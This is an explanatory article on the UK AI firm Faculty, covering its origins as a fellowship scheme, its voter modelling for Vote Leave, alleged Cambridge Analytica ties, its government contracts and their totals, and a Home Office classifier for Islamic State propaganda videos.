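# Faculty: from Vote Leave and UK government contracts to its sale to Accenture

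## What is Faculty, and who are the main people in its story?

Faculty is a London company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems for businesses and public bodies and advises them on how to use AI. Marc Warner, Angie Ma and Andrew Brookes founded it in 2014. It traded as Advanced Skills Initiative and then as ASI Data Science before becoming Faculty in February 2019. In 2016 it did data modelling for Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union in that year's referendum. It later became a regular supplier to the UK government. Dominic Cummings, who had directed Vote Leave, became the prime minister's chief adviser in July 2019, and this overlap brought the company years of scrutiny, especially during the Covid-19 pandemic. The consulting firm Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March 2026 (Accenture, 2026). The companies did not disclose the price, which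 investors put at more than $1 billion.

### A training scheme for scientists

Warner and Ma were physicists who wanted to leave academic research but found it hard. Ma said on Alejandro Cremades's podcast in 2024 that they were in their early thirties, had no work experience and were "pretty unemployable". Warner, then on a research fellowship at Harvard, came across American boot camps that retrained academics for industry. Britain had nothing similar, so the two decided to create a programme, which they at first planned to attend themselves but never did. Brookes, a computer scientist who had run an engineering team at the investment manager BlackRock, was a friend of Warner's from secondary school.

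Warner did not expect the scheme to become his career. He told Oscar Williams of the New Statesman that he meant to set it up while he thought about "bigger picture things", and stayed because he liked working with his friends (*Without Marc Warner “thousands would be dead”*, 2021). He and Ma shared an interest in AI safety, the study of how to prevent powerful AI systems from doing harm. Warner became interested through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's early writing. Ma had met the founders of the AI company DeepMind during her PhD, according to Entrepreneur UK's *Tales from the Trenches*.

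Published accounts disagree about when the company began. Williams says the three founders launched ASI Data Science in August 2015. Companies House's *Company Overview for FACULTY SCIENCE LIMITED (08873131)*, an entry in the UK's official register, gives 3 February 2014 as the date of incorporation, and Companies House's *Marc WARNER* page lists him as a director from the same day. The work also began before August 2015. In his witness statement to the public inquiry into the pandemic, Marc Warner (2023) described a trainee from the scheme helping the National Health Service (NHS) in March 2015 to understand what shapes patients' experience of GP surgeries. August 2015 may be roughly when the founders adopted the name ASI Data Science, though Williams does not say so.

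That was never the company's registered name, which was Advanced Skills Initiative Limited until 4 February 2019, when it became Faculty Science Limited. Anything written about "ASI" or "ASI Data Science" during the referendum therefore concerns the same legal entity that later held the pandemic contracts and that Accenture bought.

Sources differ on who the founders were. An early notice, the London Centre for Nanotechnology's *LCN Scientists launch Data Science Fellowship*, names Daniel Hulme, a computer science lecturer at University College London, alongside Warner and Ma, but does not mention Brookes. Later accounts, including the company's own, name Warner, Ma and Brookes.

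The founders called the scheme the Fellowship. It lasted eight weeks and was free for the trainees. On its website today, Faculty describes two weeks of intensive training followed by six weeks inside a host company, working on one of the company's problems. The host paid a fixed fee for six weeks of a physicist's or mathematician's work and a chance to see whether the person was worth hiring, which Ma compared to trying before you buy. Because the hosts paid, the founders could also recruit the strongest candidates, regardless of what they could afford.

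By the end of 2015 the founders had run three rounds, with 50 people. Numbers rose steadily after that. Faculty counts 425 trained graduates on its company history page, and Ma spoke in 2024 of more than 500. Williams reported that by 2021 between 5 and 10 per cent of the UK's doctoral students in maths, physics and engineering were applying each year, and one applicant in ten got in. Faculty could watch those it accepted at work and then offer the best of them a job. Someone who worked with Faculty early in the pandemic told Williams that the quality of its recruits was the most impressive thing about it.

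### From training to consulting and software

The company charged other businesses for access to its fellows, trained scientists who came in to solve problems. By late 2016 it was also selling consulting and training, according to City AM's *AI firm ASI Data Science raises £1.5m investment*. That year it started building its first software product, Sherlock ML, a platform on which businesses could store and process large amounts of data and data scientists could share their analyses. Donnelly (2017), in *39. ASI Data Science*, a profile for a start-ups website, credited the firm with more than 150 completed projects and listed easyJet, the BBC, Siemens and Tesco among its clients.

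Faculty began working for government early on, in 2016 according to Marc Warner, but most of its business was with the private sector. In 2020 he put the private sector's share at about 80 per cent.

Host companies paid fees from the start, so the founders could raise investment before they badly needed it. In November 2016, City AM reported a first round of £1.5m from Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers, and LocalGlobe, a London fund that invests in very young companies. In the sale announcement (Apax, 2026), LocalGlobe's co-founder Saul Klein said the fund had invested in January 2016, when the team numbered around ten. LocalGlobe may have invested months before the press reported it, or the £1.5m may combine several payments.

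The company was growing fast at the time. HuffPost's contributor biography, *Dr Marc Warner*, puts its staff at more than 40 two years after its founding. Klein's figure for January 2016 is ten, so either the company hired heavily in the referendum year or the biography uses "two years" loosely.

On 24 May 2021 Faculty (2021) announced a £30m investment from the Apax Digital Fund, a technology fund run by the private equity firm Apax, which brought total investment to nearly £40m. Apax had known the company since 2017 and had been a client before investing. Faculty's investors already included GMG Ventures, the venture fund of Guardian Media Group, whose newspaper published much of the critical reporting on Faculty's political links. According to Apax, Faculty's revenue quadrupled over the next four years and its staff grew to more than 400. By the time of the sale, its main product was Frontier,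 software that connects a client's data, AI models and business processes to support decisions.

### The people around the company

Marc Warner has led Faculty as chief executive throughout. In 2019, Theresa May's government appointed him to the AI Council, which advised ministers on AI. He often cites this appointment because it came before Boris Johnson and Cummings arrived in Downing Street.

Dominic Cummings is a political strategist who directed Vote Leave in 2016 and was Johnson's chief adviser at 10 Downing Street (No 10, the prime minister's office) from July 2019 to November 2020. He was a special adviser, a political appointee who advises a minister and may not authorise public spending, so he had no power to sign a contract with Faculty or anyone else. But Johnson listened to him, and he had a say in whom No 10 invited to meetings.

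Cummings has publicly praised Marc Warner. In May 2021 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee and Health and Social Care Committee jointly questioned Cummings about the pandemic. By Williams's account, he told them that if he had been prime minister he would have put Warner "in charge of this whole thing". It is less clear how close the two men were. Williams's source from the pandemic work saw "some form of friendship" but could not tell how deep it went, and remarked that Cummings tends to speak in superlatives. Warner told the inquiry that he had worked with Cummings in the past, and listed him among the people he knew personally before the pandemic.

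Ben Warner, Marc's younger brother and also a physicist, connects the company, the campaign and No 10 more directly than anyone else. In *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (2023), he told the inquiry that he went to ASI Data Science in September 2015 to learn machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data, for use in his physics research. He stayed, and from 2016 led a team of data scientists. While there he worked on the Vote Leave campaign as a data science consultant. In September 2019 he left to work on polling at Hanbury Strategy, a political consultancy that Vote Leave's former communications director had co-founded.

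Ben Warner joined No 10 on 13 December 2019, the day after the general election that gave Johnson his majority. Cummings had suggested it because he thought No 10 lacked expertise in data and analysis. Warner said that when he arrived, nobody there specialised in science, analytics, data or technology. He became a special adviser mainly because No 10 could appoint one quickly, and he reported to Cummings for about a year. Officials found the arrangement odd, so in February 2020 they tried to move him to a different kind of post. He objected because nobody could tell him what it would pay, and he remained a special adviser until he left on 18 May 2021.

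In the same statement, he describes himself as an outsider to party politics who is not a Conservative member and has never been involved with a political party. Press reports in December 2019 had said he ran the Conservatives' private computer model for that month's election, which seems to conflict with his claim that he was never involved with a party. He left Faculty three months before he entered government, so he was never employed by both at the same time.

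John Gibson, who leads Faculty's commercial strategy, spent more than a decade in government before he joined, most recently in the prime minister's policy unit. Vote Leave was therefore not the company's only source of knowledge about Whitehall. Lord Agnew, a Conservative minister at the Cabinet Office during the pandemic, owned shares in the company.

### How a UK public body buys services

Much of the dispute about Faculty concerns how it got its government work, which varied by contract. Until February 2025, the main rules for public buyers in England were the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. Buyers normally had to hold some form of competition for contracts above a threshold, which in 2020 was roughly £120,000 for a central government department buying services. The rules were looser for contracts below the threshold.

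In an open competition, the buyer publishes a notice that sets out what it wants and how it will judge the bids. Any company may bid, and officials score the bids on quality and price. By Marc Warner's account, Faculty won its main pre-pandemic health contract this way. NHSX, the unit that led digital policy for the health service in England, held the competition in December 2019 and chose Faculty in January 2020. The contract dates from 13 February.

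A framework agreement splits government purchasing into two stages. First, a central purchasing body, such as the Crown Commercial Service, runs a large competition for places on a list of approved suppliers, who accept standard terms and often a ceiling on their daily rates. Departments then buy from the list. Depending on the framework's rules, they may hold a small competition among the listed companies or pick one without a competition for that particular job.

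In a direct award, the buyer chooses a supplier without inviting other bids. The 2015 rules allowed this for large contracts only in narrow circumstances, such as when only one company could do the work, or when extreme urgency that the buyer could not have foreseen left no time for a competition. In guidance issued in March 2020, the government reminded public bodies that the pandemic could meet the urgency test. A direct award can be lawful, but without rival bids to compare, the public has little beyond the buyer's word on why the company was chosen and whether the price was fair.

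The contract values quoted in newspapers also need care. They usually come from the notice a public body publishes when it awards a contract, and they are estimates or upper limits. They may include optional extra years that the buyer never takes up or days of work that it never orders, and some include VAT while others don't. Later amendments can raise the total. Departments publish their actual payments above £25,000 in separate lists. The total of Faculty's award notices may therefore be well above or below what the company received.

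The work can also change after a notice is published. Marc Warner told the inquiry that when Faculty began helping with the pandemic in March 2020, it did so under its existing NHSX contract, alongside the tasks for which NHSX had originally hired it.

### Timeline

- 3 February 2014: the founders incorporate Advanced Skills Initiative Limited.
- 2016: the company works for Vote Leave, takes on its first government work and raises £1.5m.
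- 4 February 2019: it changes its name to Faculty. Cummings enters No 10 in July, and Ben Warner follows in December.
- 2020: Faculty signs its NHSX contract on 13 February and starts work on the Covid-19 response on 3 March. Cummings leaves Downing Street in November.
- 24 May 2021: Faculty announces the £30m investment from the Apax Digital Fund, six days after Ben Warner leaves No 10.
- 6 January 2026: Accenture agrees to buy the company. The headline of Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) compares it to Palantir, the American data company that worked beside it on the NHS's pandemic data.
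- 16 March 2026: Accenture completes the purchase, and Marc Warner becomes its chief technology officer while continuing to run Faculty.

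## What did Faculty do for Vote Leave?

Faculty, then trading as ASI Data Science, built statistical models of the electorate for Vote Leave in 2016. Campaigns use such models to decide which voters their adverts and volunteers should target. Vote Leave paid about £114,000 for the work. A digital agency in Leeds seems to have built the campaign's canvassing software, and a Canadian company, AggregateIQ, placed its online adverts.

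Neither Faculty nor Vote Leave appears to have published the models, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of what Cummings wrote afterwards, a few short remarks from the Warner brothers, and the invoices and spending return that Vote Leave gave the Electoral Commission, which regulates referendums.

### Cummings's physicists

In October 2016, four months after the vote, Cummings published a blog post about Vote Leave's use of data. He wrote that the campaign had needed to do things with data "that have never been done before". Carrington (2016) quoted this line with some scepticism in *The Vote Leave campaign wasn’t as clever as it thinks it was*. Cummings had hired physicists for the data work, but he did not name them.

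The journalist Carole Cadwalladr identified the company in May 2017 in an Observer investigation, which the European Press Prize republished as *The Great British Brexit Robbery* (2017). She had found payments to an "Advanced Skills Institute" among Vote Leave's invoices. It took her weeks to realise that this was ASI Data Science, whose registered name was Advanced Skills Initiative. In books about the referendum, Cummings's colleagues had talked of "Dom's astrophysicists", whom he kept "a tightly guarded secret".

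The Warners have said little in public about the work, except that Ben Warner described himself to the pandemic inquiry as a consultant to the campaign. His profile at the London School of Economics, where he has held an appointment since 2025, describes him as "the architect of the data and marketing strategy". That would be a larger role, because an architect of the marketing strategy would have helped to decide how Vote Leave spent most of its money, while a consultant might only have supplied forecasts for others to act on. Both descriptions could be accurate, but the profile is the only source for the second.

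### How a campaign model works

Carrington, a former Labour staffer, inferred the method from Cummings's remarks. He thought Vote Leave had polled a sample of people, used their answers to predict how likely each voter in the country was to back Leave, and checked the predictions on the doorstep. He said the main parties and Stronger In, the official Remain campaign, did the same. The details of Faculty's version are not public, but the general method is well established.

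Pollsters ask a few thousand people how they will vote and record their age, education and other traits. The modeller works out how support varies with those traits, then applies the result to people nobody has polled, using the census, the electoral register and sometimes commercial data. In its simplest form, the estimate for an area *a* is

$$S_a = \sum_g w_{a,g}\, p_g$$

where $w_{a,g}$ is the share of the area's voters who belong to group *g*, and $p_g$ is that group's support for Leave in the poll. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of non-graduates and 35 per cent of graduates support Leave. In a town where 80 per cent of voters are non-graduates, the estimate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 35, or 55 per cent. In a city where 40 per cent are non-graduates, it is 45 per cent. A real model uses many traits at once. Some combinations of traits then have only a handful of respondents,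 so the modeller usually pulls the estimates for small groups towards those for similar, larger ones.

Canvassing provides a check on the model's estimates. If canvassers find 45 per cent support where the model predicted 55, the modeller lowers the estimate there and, to a lesser degree, in similar places. Cummings wrote in his post that the models "helped us target the ground campaign resources" and that data from the ground campaign in turn "helped test and refine the models".

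In a general election, parties concentrate on marginal seats, but a referendum counts every vote equally wherever the voter lives. A referendum campaign's best targets are people who are likely to vote, could be swayed by a message and can be reached cheaply. A voter with a 95 per cent chance of backing Leave is hardly worth a persuasive advert, though she may be worth a reminder to vote. A voter at 50 per cent looks more promising, but she may be torn, or she may have decided long ago and the modeller knows too little about her to tell. To find out whom its adverts persuade, a campaign has to show them to some people, withhold them from similar people, and compare the two groups.

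Cummings described a simpler kind of testing, in which Vote Leave ran many versions of its adverts, then "dropped the less effective and reinforced the most effective". Carrington replied that Facebook's advertising software does this automatically. The responses an advertiser can see on Facebook are also things like clicks, which may have little to do with how people vote.

### VICS and the doorstep

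Cummings released the campaign's Voter Intention Collection System (VICS) with his post, and Carrington tried it out. He found an ordinary canvassing website, where volunteers could print lists of voters to visit and record how they planned to vote. He wrote that campaigns had used similar software since the late 1980s. Judging by the code, a Leeds agency with no physicists on its staff had built VICS. It was therefore probably not Faculty's product, although it collected data that Faculty's models could use. Carrington never saw those models, and the plainness of VICS is weak evidence about them.

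Carrington also found a file, which he warned might be incomplete, listing how many voters the campaign had spoken to in each constituency. If it was complete, Vote Leave spoke to 120,621 people over a year, less than 0.3 per cent of the electorate. It had 8,880 conversations across the Leave-leaning regions of northern England, which provided nearly a quarter of the Leave vote. The median constituency had 31. Carrington wrote that a major party would hope for at least 1,000 a week in a competitive seat as a general election approached. He doubted the campaign's claim that more than 12,000 activists had canvassed every week in the last ten weeks.

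If the file is anywhere near complete, the doorstep data can't have refined the models much at local level. Even a perfectly random sample of 31 answers would leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way on an area's support. All 120,000 answers together could still have shown which kinds of voter the models misjudged, unless volunteers mostly chose streets where they expected a welcome.

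Carrington also questioned the campaign's targeting, because only four in ten of the people it spoke to supported Leave. This criticism is less convincing, since a campaign looking for undecided voters should not expect most of them to be on its side already.

### AggregateIQ and the adverts

Vote Leave spent far more on online advertising. The Observer reported that the campaign spent £3.9m, more than half of its official £7m budget, with AggregateIQ, a small firm in Victoria, British Columbia.

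The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, looked into how AggregateIQ chose who saw the adverts. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the ICO (2020) said that Vote Leave had given the firm personal data, which it used to create "lookalike audiences" on Facebook. To create one, an advertiser gives Facebook a list of people, and Facebook finds other users who resemble them. AggregateIQ built another audience from visitors to a Vote Leave website. The ICO also described targeting that sorted voters by how persuadable they seemed, but did not say who had sorted them.

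Faculty's models were most plausibly used to target adverts. Cummings later released figures, reported by The Canary, and said Vote Leave had concentrated most of its advertising money on the last ten days and on about 9 million "persuadables", whom "the data science team" had identified "from a variety of sources". Vote Leave ran 309 million online adverts in the ten-week campaign, or about 34 for each of those people if nobody else saw any. Cummings did not say how much of the team's work Faculty did. Byline Times' *Poachers to Gamekeepers?* (2020) reported, without naming a source, that the company had used machine learning to help the campaign target its audiences.

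Coburg (2024), in *Firm that ran fake news advertising for Brexit campaign is rebranded*, went further and called Faculty the agency responsible for Vote Leave's advertising. His evidence was five invoices in the Electoral Commission's database for work that included "advertising". This is too little to support the claim, because electoral law sorts referendum spending into set categories, including advertising and market research, but has none for data modelling. A campaign that buys a model to help target its adverts therefore has to report the cost under another category, which could be advertising.

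There is also no sign that Faculty wrote the adverts. Vote Leave's most criticised messages were that Turkey was joining the EU and that Britain would recover £350m a week by leaving. The UK Statistics Authority called the £350m figure a "clear misuse of official statistics". Bright (2021) was generally critical of Faculty in *Vote Leave Data Firm Scores £2.4 Million Government Contract*, but accepted that there was no evidence the company had devised these messages.

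### What Vote Leave paid

Published accounts put Faculty's fee at either £114,000 or about £70,000. The Observer reported that Vote Leave had paid the company £114,000 but declared only £71,000 to the Electoral Commission. The newspaper called the £43,000 difference an underdeclaration. Middle East Eye's *Home Office-backed data scientists fighting IS online worked on projects with SCL* took its figure of about £72,000 from the declared expenses. The lower figure is therefore the part that Vote Leave counted as referendum spending. The best estimate of what Faculty received is £114,000, though it relies on one newspaper's reading of the invoices.

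VAT at 20 per cent would raise £71,000 to only about £85,000, so it does not explain the gap, but timing might. The legal spending limit covered campaigning in the ten weeks before the vote, and Vote Leave had been running adverts since October 2015. In Cummings's later figures, only £3.3m of one £6.6m block of spending fell within the ten weeks. But a campaign must also declare anything it bought earlier and used during that period, which could well include a model of the electorate. Without knowing when Faculty did the work and how Vote Leave used it, one can't say whether the £43,000 belonged on the return.

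The Electoral Commission concluded in July 2018 that Vote Leave had misreported 43 items worth £236,501.44 in its spending return, according to Police Professional's *Vote Leave referred to MPS for 'serious breaches of the law'*. It is unclear whether any of Faculty's invoices were among them. Even if they were, the law makes the campaign, not its suppliers, responsible for the return.

Cummings described Vote Leave in the Spectator as a "~£10 million startup". On that figure, Faculty's fee was a little over 1 per cent of the campaign's money. Faculty's influence may have been greater than that share if the campaign used its models to help decide how to spend the millions that went on adverts.

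### Was the data science decisive?

Cummings presented the physicists' work as an advantage that the other side lacked. That claim matters because the result was close. Leave won by 17,410,742 votes to 16,141,241, a margin of 1,269,501, so the result would have been reversed if 634,751 Leave voters, less than 2 per cent of those who voted, had switched to Remain. Cummings made much the same point on his blog, where he wrote that "about 600,000" people, a little more than 1 per cent of the electorate, had settled the result.

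With a margin that thin, though, many factors can look decisive, and Cummings has credited several. An Observer article on News Sniffer quotes him as saying of AggregateIQ that "we couldn't have done it without them". In a 2017 speech, partly reproduced in *Dominic Cummings explains why Leave won the Brexit referendum* by the blogger pvewood (2019), he argued that three changes in the world since his campaign against the euro had turned opinion against the EU, and he put immigration first. These claims are compatible, because Leave might have lost if any one of these factors had been missing. But that would make the modelling one of many necessary conditions, which is a much weaker claim than that it won the referendum.

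Without Faculty, Vote Leave would still have advertised and had Facebook's own targeting tools. To have tipped the result, the modelling must therefore have gained some 635,000 more switchers than an ordinary campaign would have, or about 7 per cent of the 9 million persuadables. If standard tools would have persuaded 3 per cent of them, and better models raised this to 4 per cent, the gain would be 90,000 people, about a seventh of the number needed. These percentages are invented, but nobody has published real ones.

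Such numbers would be hard to produce even with Vote Leave's cooperation. The ballot is secret, so the campaign could not see how the people it targeted had voted. It could have estimated the effect by leaving some randomly chosen areas without model-based targeting and comparing their results with the rest, but there is no public record that it did. The campaign also changed its adverts, spending and choice of audience at the same time, especially in the final days. Remain was using similar methods, which may have cancelled part of the effect.

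Outside observers have mostly found the digital campaign less novel than Cummings did. Bangor University's Network for Media and Persuasive Communication judged in *written evidence (DAD0019)* to Parliament that the campaign matched wider trends in political campaigning in many ways. Carrington thought that data and direct mail make a difference only at the margins, and that Leave won because it tapped into discontent with the status quo. But a marginal effect could have decided a vote this close.

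Philip Howard, an Oxford professor, studied Vote Leave's overspending. According to The New European's report on his work, the campaign had reached its legal spending limit and should have stopped advertising online on the afternoon of 21 June, two days before the vote. Stronger In had to stop on the last day. The studies Howard used found that between 20 and 30 per cent of voters make up or change their minds in the final week, so late adverts had a large audience of people still deciding. That is a reason to think the volume of advertising mattered, but it does not help separate the effect of Faculty's models from the effect of more adverts.

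### The alleged links to Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy in the SCL group, worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and became notorious for using data taken from Facebook users without their consent. Cadwalladr reported that data scientists had moved between ASI and Cambridge Analytica in both directions, that the two companies had hosted events together, and that videos showed ASI data scientists presenting Cambridge Analytica's personality models. ASI told her that it had no formal relationship with Cambridge Analytica.

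Middle East Eye reported in 2018 that trainees on ASI's fellowship had done at least ten projects since 2014 for SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's affiliate. In 2015, one fellow, Jack Hansom, used people's Facebook "likes" to predict their personalities so that a campaign could aim its adverts at individuals. Other projects involved estimating how likely people were to vote, comparing candidates for the US presidency, and "micro-targeting", or tailoring political messages to very small groups or single voters. Host companies paid £15,000 to take part. If SCL paid that for each project, it spent at least £150,000, more than Vote Leave did.

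In its statement *Cambridge Analytica* (2018), Faculty replied that SCL was one of more than 110 organisations to have recruited through the fellowship. According to the statement, SCL chose and managed the projects and kept the data on its own systems, ASI only trained and mentored the interns, and the last placement was in 2016. The company also said that, apart from these internships, ASI had never worked with SCL or Cambridge Analytica "formally or informally", and that none of its own work had involved private Facebook data or micro-targeting.

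This reply fits the reported facts only if the fellows' projects count as SCL's work and not ASI's. ASI recruited the fellows, trained them, mentored them during the placements and charged for them. It may never have touched the data, but it helped SCL develop methods of political targeting. Cadwalladr also reported that Cummings's physicists had built models with data "scraped" off Facebook. If that data came from public pages, it was not "private", the word used in the reply, and both accounts could be true.

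None of this shows that the two companies worked together on the referendum, and Middle East Eye found no suggestion that they had. Cadwalladr's case for Cambridge Analytica's involvement rested mainly on AggregateIQ, which had built software for the firm, and on two members of Vote Leave's team who had been consultants to Cambridge Analytica and SCL. Cummings wrote that Cambridge Analytica had "~0% role" in the referendum.

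The ICO's inquiry largely supports him on this point. Its staff examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In October 2020 Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, concluded that SCL and Cambridge Analytica had not been involved in the referendum, apart from early enquiries about UK Independence Party data that they did not appear to have pursued. She found no evidence that Vote Leave had shared personal data with the smaller Leave groups that also used AggregateIQ, but her staff had not examined why all these groups chose AggregateIQ. Her conclusion about the referendum does not change what is known about the fellowship projects, which concerned SCL's other business and which neither company disputed.

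### The penalties and the end of political work

Two regulators penalised Vote Leave, but neither penalty was a finding against Faculty. The Electoral Commission fined the campaign £61,000 in July 2018, made up of £41,000 for three offences and £20,000 for a fourth (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2022). The main offence concerned £675,000 that Vote Leave spent with AggregateIQ through BeLeave, a small youth group, and did not declare. This put the campaign almost £500,000 over its £7m spending limit, Hui reported for the Associated Press. Vote Leave dropped its appeal and paid the fine in March 2019, according to an Independent article quoted by LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections. The Commission had also referred the matter to the police, who closed their investigation in 2020 without charges.

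The ICO fined Vote Leave £40,000 for sending text messages unlawfully. In its wider inquiry into organisations on both sides of the referendum, the ICO found no significant breaches that called for further formal action.

Faculty decided in 2018 to stop taking on political work. A spokesperson told Bright in 2021 that the company "did not anticipate" that working as a contractor for an official campaign would become so controversial. By 2018 it had reasons to want some distance from campaigning, as reporters were asking about Cambridge Analytica, the Electoral Commission was investigating Vote Leave, and the Home Office was promoting a tool Faculty had built to detect Islamic State propaganda. Faculty continued to deal with Cummings, whose own company, Dynamic Maps, paid it more than £250,000 for work that neither side would explain.

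## Which government contracts did Faculty win from 2018 to 2021, and how were they awarded?

By June 2021, press reports credited Faculty with 17 government contracts worth £8.3m. It won the largest of its main contracts, a £2.4m project on online safety data, in an open competition with eight bids. Departments more often hired it through framework agreements, and for most of those contracts the public record does not show whether any other company could compete. Its best-known early project, a tool for detecting Islamic State videos, did well in tests, but no company had adopted it a year after its launch.

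### The main contracts

Most of the details come from award notices on Contracts Finder (2019), the government's register of public contracts. Two more notices are on TED, the European Union's register: *Technical Analysis and Comparison of Approaches to Bias Identification and Mitigation* (2020) and *Online Harms Data Transformation* (2021). Tussell, which compiles procurement data, lists another two, *Advanced Analytics Taskforce 2019* (2020) and *Provision of Strategic Support to the NHSX AI Lab* (2020). The Independent's *Isis videos targeted by artificial intelligence that can detect propaganda* reports the Home Office's payment for the video detector. DCMS is the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

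| Buyer | Award date | Stated value | Purpose | Route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office | Work began September 2017 | £600,000 | Detecting Islamic State videos | Unclear | The Independent |
| DCMS | 21 December 2018 | £250,000 | Review of AI adoption in government | Open competition | Contracts Finder |
| Cabinet Office | 23 August 2019 | £95,000 | Analysts to build a service for collecting project data | Framework | Contracts Finder |
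| NHSX | 13 February 2020 | £930,000 | Support for its AI Lab, including Covid-19 work | Framework | Contracts Finder |
| DCMS, for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 19 March 2020 | £125,000 | Comparing ways to find and reduce bias in algorithms | Open competition, four bids | TED |
| Business department | 20 March 2020 | £264,000 | Tracking the effect of Covid-19 on industry | Unclear | Tussell |
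| NHSX | 1 April 2020 | £2.33m | Support for its AI Lab | Framework | Tussell |
| Housing ministry | 9 April 2020 | £400,000 | Data scientists for its Covid-19 response | Framework, one bidder | Contracts Finder |
| Business department | 23 June 2020 | £120,000 | More analysis of Covid-19 and industry | Framework | Contracts Finder |
| Home Office | 22 December 2020 | £2m over three years | Data science for law enforcement | Framework | Contracts Finder |
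| DCMS | 11 January 2021 | £2,380,490 | Opening up data on online harms | Open competition, eight bids | TED |
| Serious Fraud Office | 31 August 2021 | £125,000 | Exploring uses of AI on its data | Framework | Contracts Finder |

Contracts Finder uses the same label for framework purchases whether or not there was a small competition. None of the notices records a direct award outside a framework, but some of the framework purchases may have been awarded directly, without any competition.

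Marc Warner told the pandemic inquiry that Faculty had won its first NHSX contract in a competition. The contract notice lists it as a purchase under G-Cloud 11, a framework with thousands of suppliers, from which buyers normally choose by comparing catalogue entries and prices. NHSX may well have compared several companies, but it did not hold an open competition, as DCMS did for its three contracts.

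### Why the press totals differ

In May 2020 the Guardian reported that Faculty had won seven government contracts in 18 months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Brexit-Related Firm Wins Government Contracts Related to AI and Data Mining* put their total at around £280,000, and The New World's *AI firm hired by Vote Leave wins seven government contracts* put it at more than £280,000. But just two contracts add up to that amount, the £250,000 AI review and a £32,000 scheme from 2018 that placed data scientists in city governments. Infosecurity Magazine also listed the business department's £264,000 contract and the Home Office's £600,000 one, which bring the total to about £1.15m. The Home Office contract arguably doesn't belong in an 18-month count, because that period began around November 2018, nine months after the Home Office unveiled the finished tool.

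A month later, the housing contract had come to light and the count had risen to at least nine contracts since 2018, worth at least £1.6m, according to Privacy International's *Faculty wins £400,000 UK government contract to analyse social media data*. Adding the housing ministry's £400,000 and the Cabinet Office's £95,000 to the four contracts above gives £1.64m, so the reported total may cover only six of the nine.

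By July, Faculty had won at least 13 contracts worth about £3m since early 2018, according to The Week's *Vote Leave's AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m*. The Independent described the 13 as central government work. The contracts in the table up to that point, plus the city scheme, total £2.8m using only the lower NHSX figure.

The total is uncertain because the £2.33m NHSX contract may have either replaced the £930,000 one or been additional to it. The two notices have similar descriptions, and their dates overlap by four months. The main contracts up to January 2021 add up to £7.2m with only the smaller NHSX contract, £8.6m with only the larger, and £9.5m with both. The press total of £8.3m in June 2021 falls within that range. Most of the rise since July 2020 came from two awards made less than three weeks apart, £2m from the Home Office and £2.38m from DCMS.

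Late publication also lowered the earlier counts. The housing ministry published its notice six weeks after the work began. The notice for the £930,000 contract appeared on 25 November 2020, nearly four months after the contract ended. BidSonar's *FACULTY SCIENCE LIMITED*, a page on a tender-tracking website, lists 13 awards from 2018 to 2020 and four in 2021. The total of 17 matches the press figure only by coincidence, since one of the 2021 awards was made in August.

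These sums also differ from what Faculty was paid. The Home Office's £2m covered three years, so if spending was even, Faculty would have received less than £350,000 of it by June 2021. For the AI review, Tussell's *Cross Government AI Adoption Review* (2019) lists an awarded value of £219,000 and a contract value of £250,000. When the housing ministry amended its contract, it published a second notice on Contracts Finder (2020), again with a value of £400,000, so adding the two notices together would count the same money twice.

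### The Home Office's video detector

In February 2018 the Home Office announced that it and Faculty had developed software to recognise Islamic State propaganda videos as people uploaded them. According to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, the software detected 94 per cent of the videos in tests "with 99.995% accuracy". Britain had suffered a series of terrorist attacks in 2017, and ministers wanted internet companies to remove propaganda faster. Most links to a new video appeared within two hours of its release. The Home Office had found Islamic State supporters using more than 400 platforms in 2017, and it aimed the tool mainly at smaller platforms, which could not afford to build their own.

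The tool was a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into categories. Its developers start with videos they know to be propaganda and others they know to be harmless. They convert each video into measurements of its pictures and sound, and the program adjusts the weight of each measurement until its scores separate the two groups. It can then score new videos and flag any that score above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer harmless videos but misses more propaganda, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

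Faculty trained its classifier on more than 1,000 Islamic State videos. Faculty's *Lesson 01 Home Office* describes combining several kinds of evidence, including songs, imagery and recognisable people. Faculty also transcribed the speech and analysed the text, which was harder in 2017 than it is now. The tool used no information about the person uploading the video. Tom Drew, the official who led the project and later joined Faculty, wanted to show that the media files alone were enough.

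YouTube's engineers had told the Home Office that they would consider such a tool workable only if it wrongly flagged no more than 0.005 per cent of harmless videos, or five in 100,000. Faculty needed a very large sample to test for errors this rare, so it spent several weeks downloading the first few thousand videos uploaded each hour, until it had hundreds of thousands. At that rate, even a sample of 300,000 would be expected to produce only about 15 false alarms, and chance could easily make it ten or twenty.

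If a platform receives $N$ uploads and a share $s$ of them are Islamic State videos, the claimed rates give

$$\text{correct flags} = 0.94\,sN, \qquad \text{false alarms} = 0.00005\,(1-s)N.$$

Suppose a million uploads include 100 Islamic State videos. The tool catches 94, misses six and wrongly flags about 50 others. Someone has to look at about 144 videos, and about two-thirds of the flags are right. If the million uploads include only ten Islamic State videos, there are still about 50 false alarms, and only about one flag in six is right. If they include 1,000, about 95 per cent of the flags are right.

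The Home Office initially claimed that only 50 videos in a million would need human review. It and Faculty admitted to Channel 4's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists* that this was wrong. Reviewers would also have to check the correct flags to find the false alarms. "Accuracy" was also an odd word for the 99.995% figure, which is the share of harmless videos that the tool leaves alone. In the example with 100 Islamic State videos, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

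Techdirt's *UK's New 'Extremist Content' Filter Will Probably Just End Up Clogged* (2018) repeated similar arithmetic from The Register and argued that false alarms could far outnumber correct flags on a site as large as YouTube. That assumes the number of Islamic State videos stays the same as uploads grow. If larger sites attract proportionally more propaganda, the share of correct flags does not change. Faculty put YouTube's traffic at five million uploads a day, which would mean 250 false alarms a day, few enough for one moderator to check.

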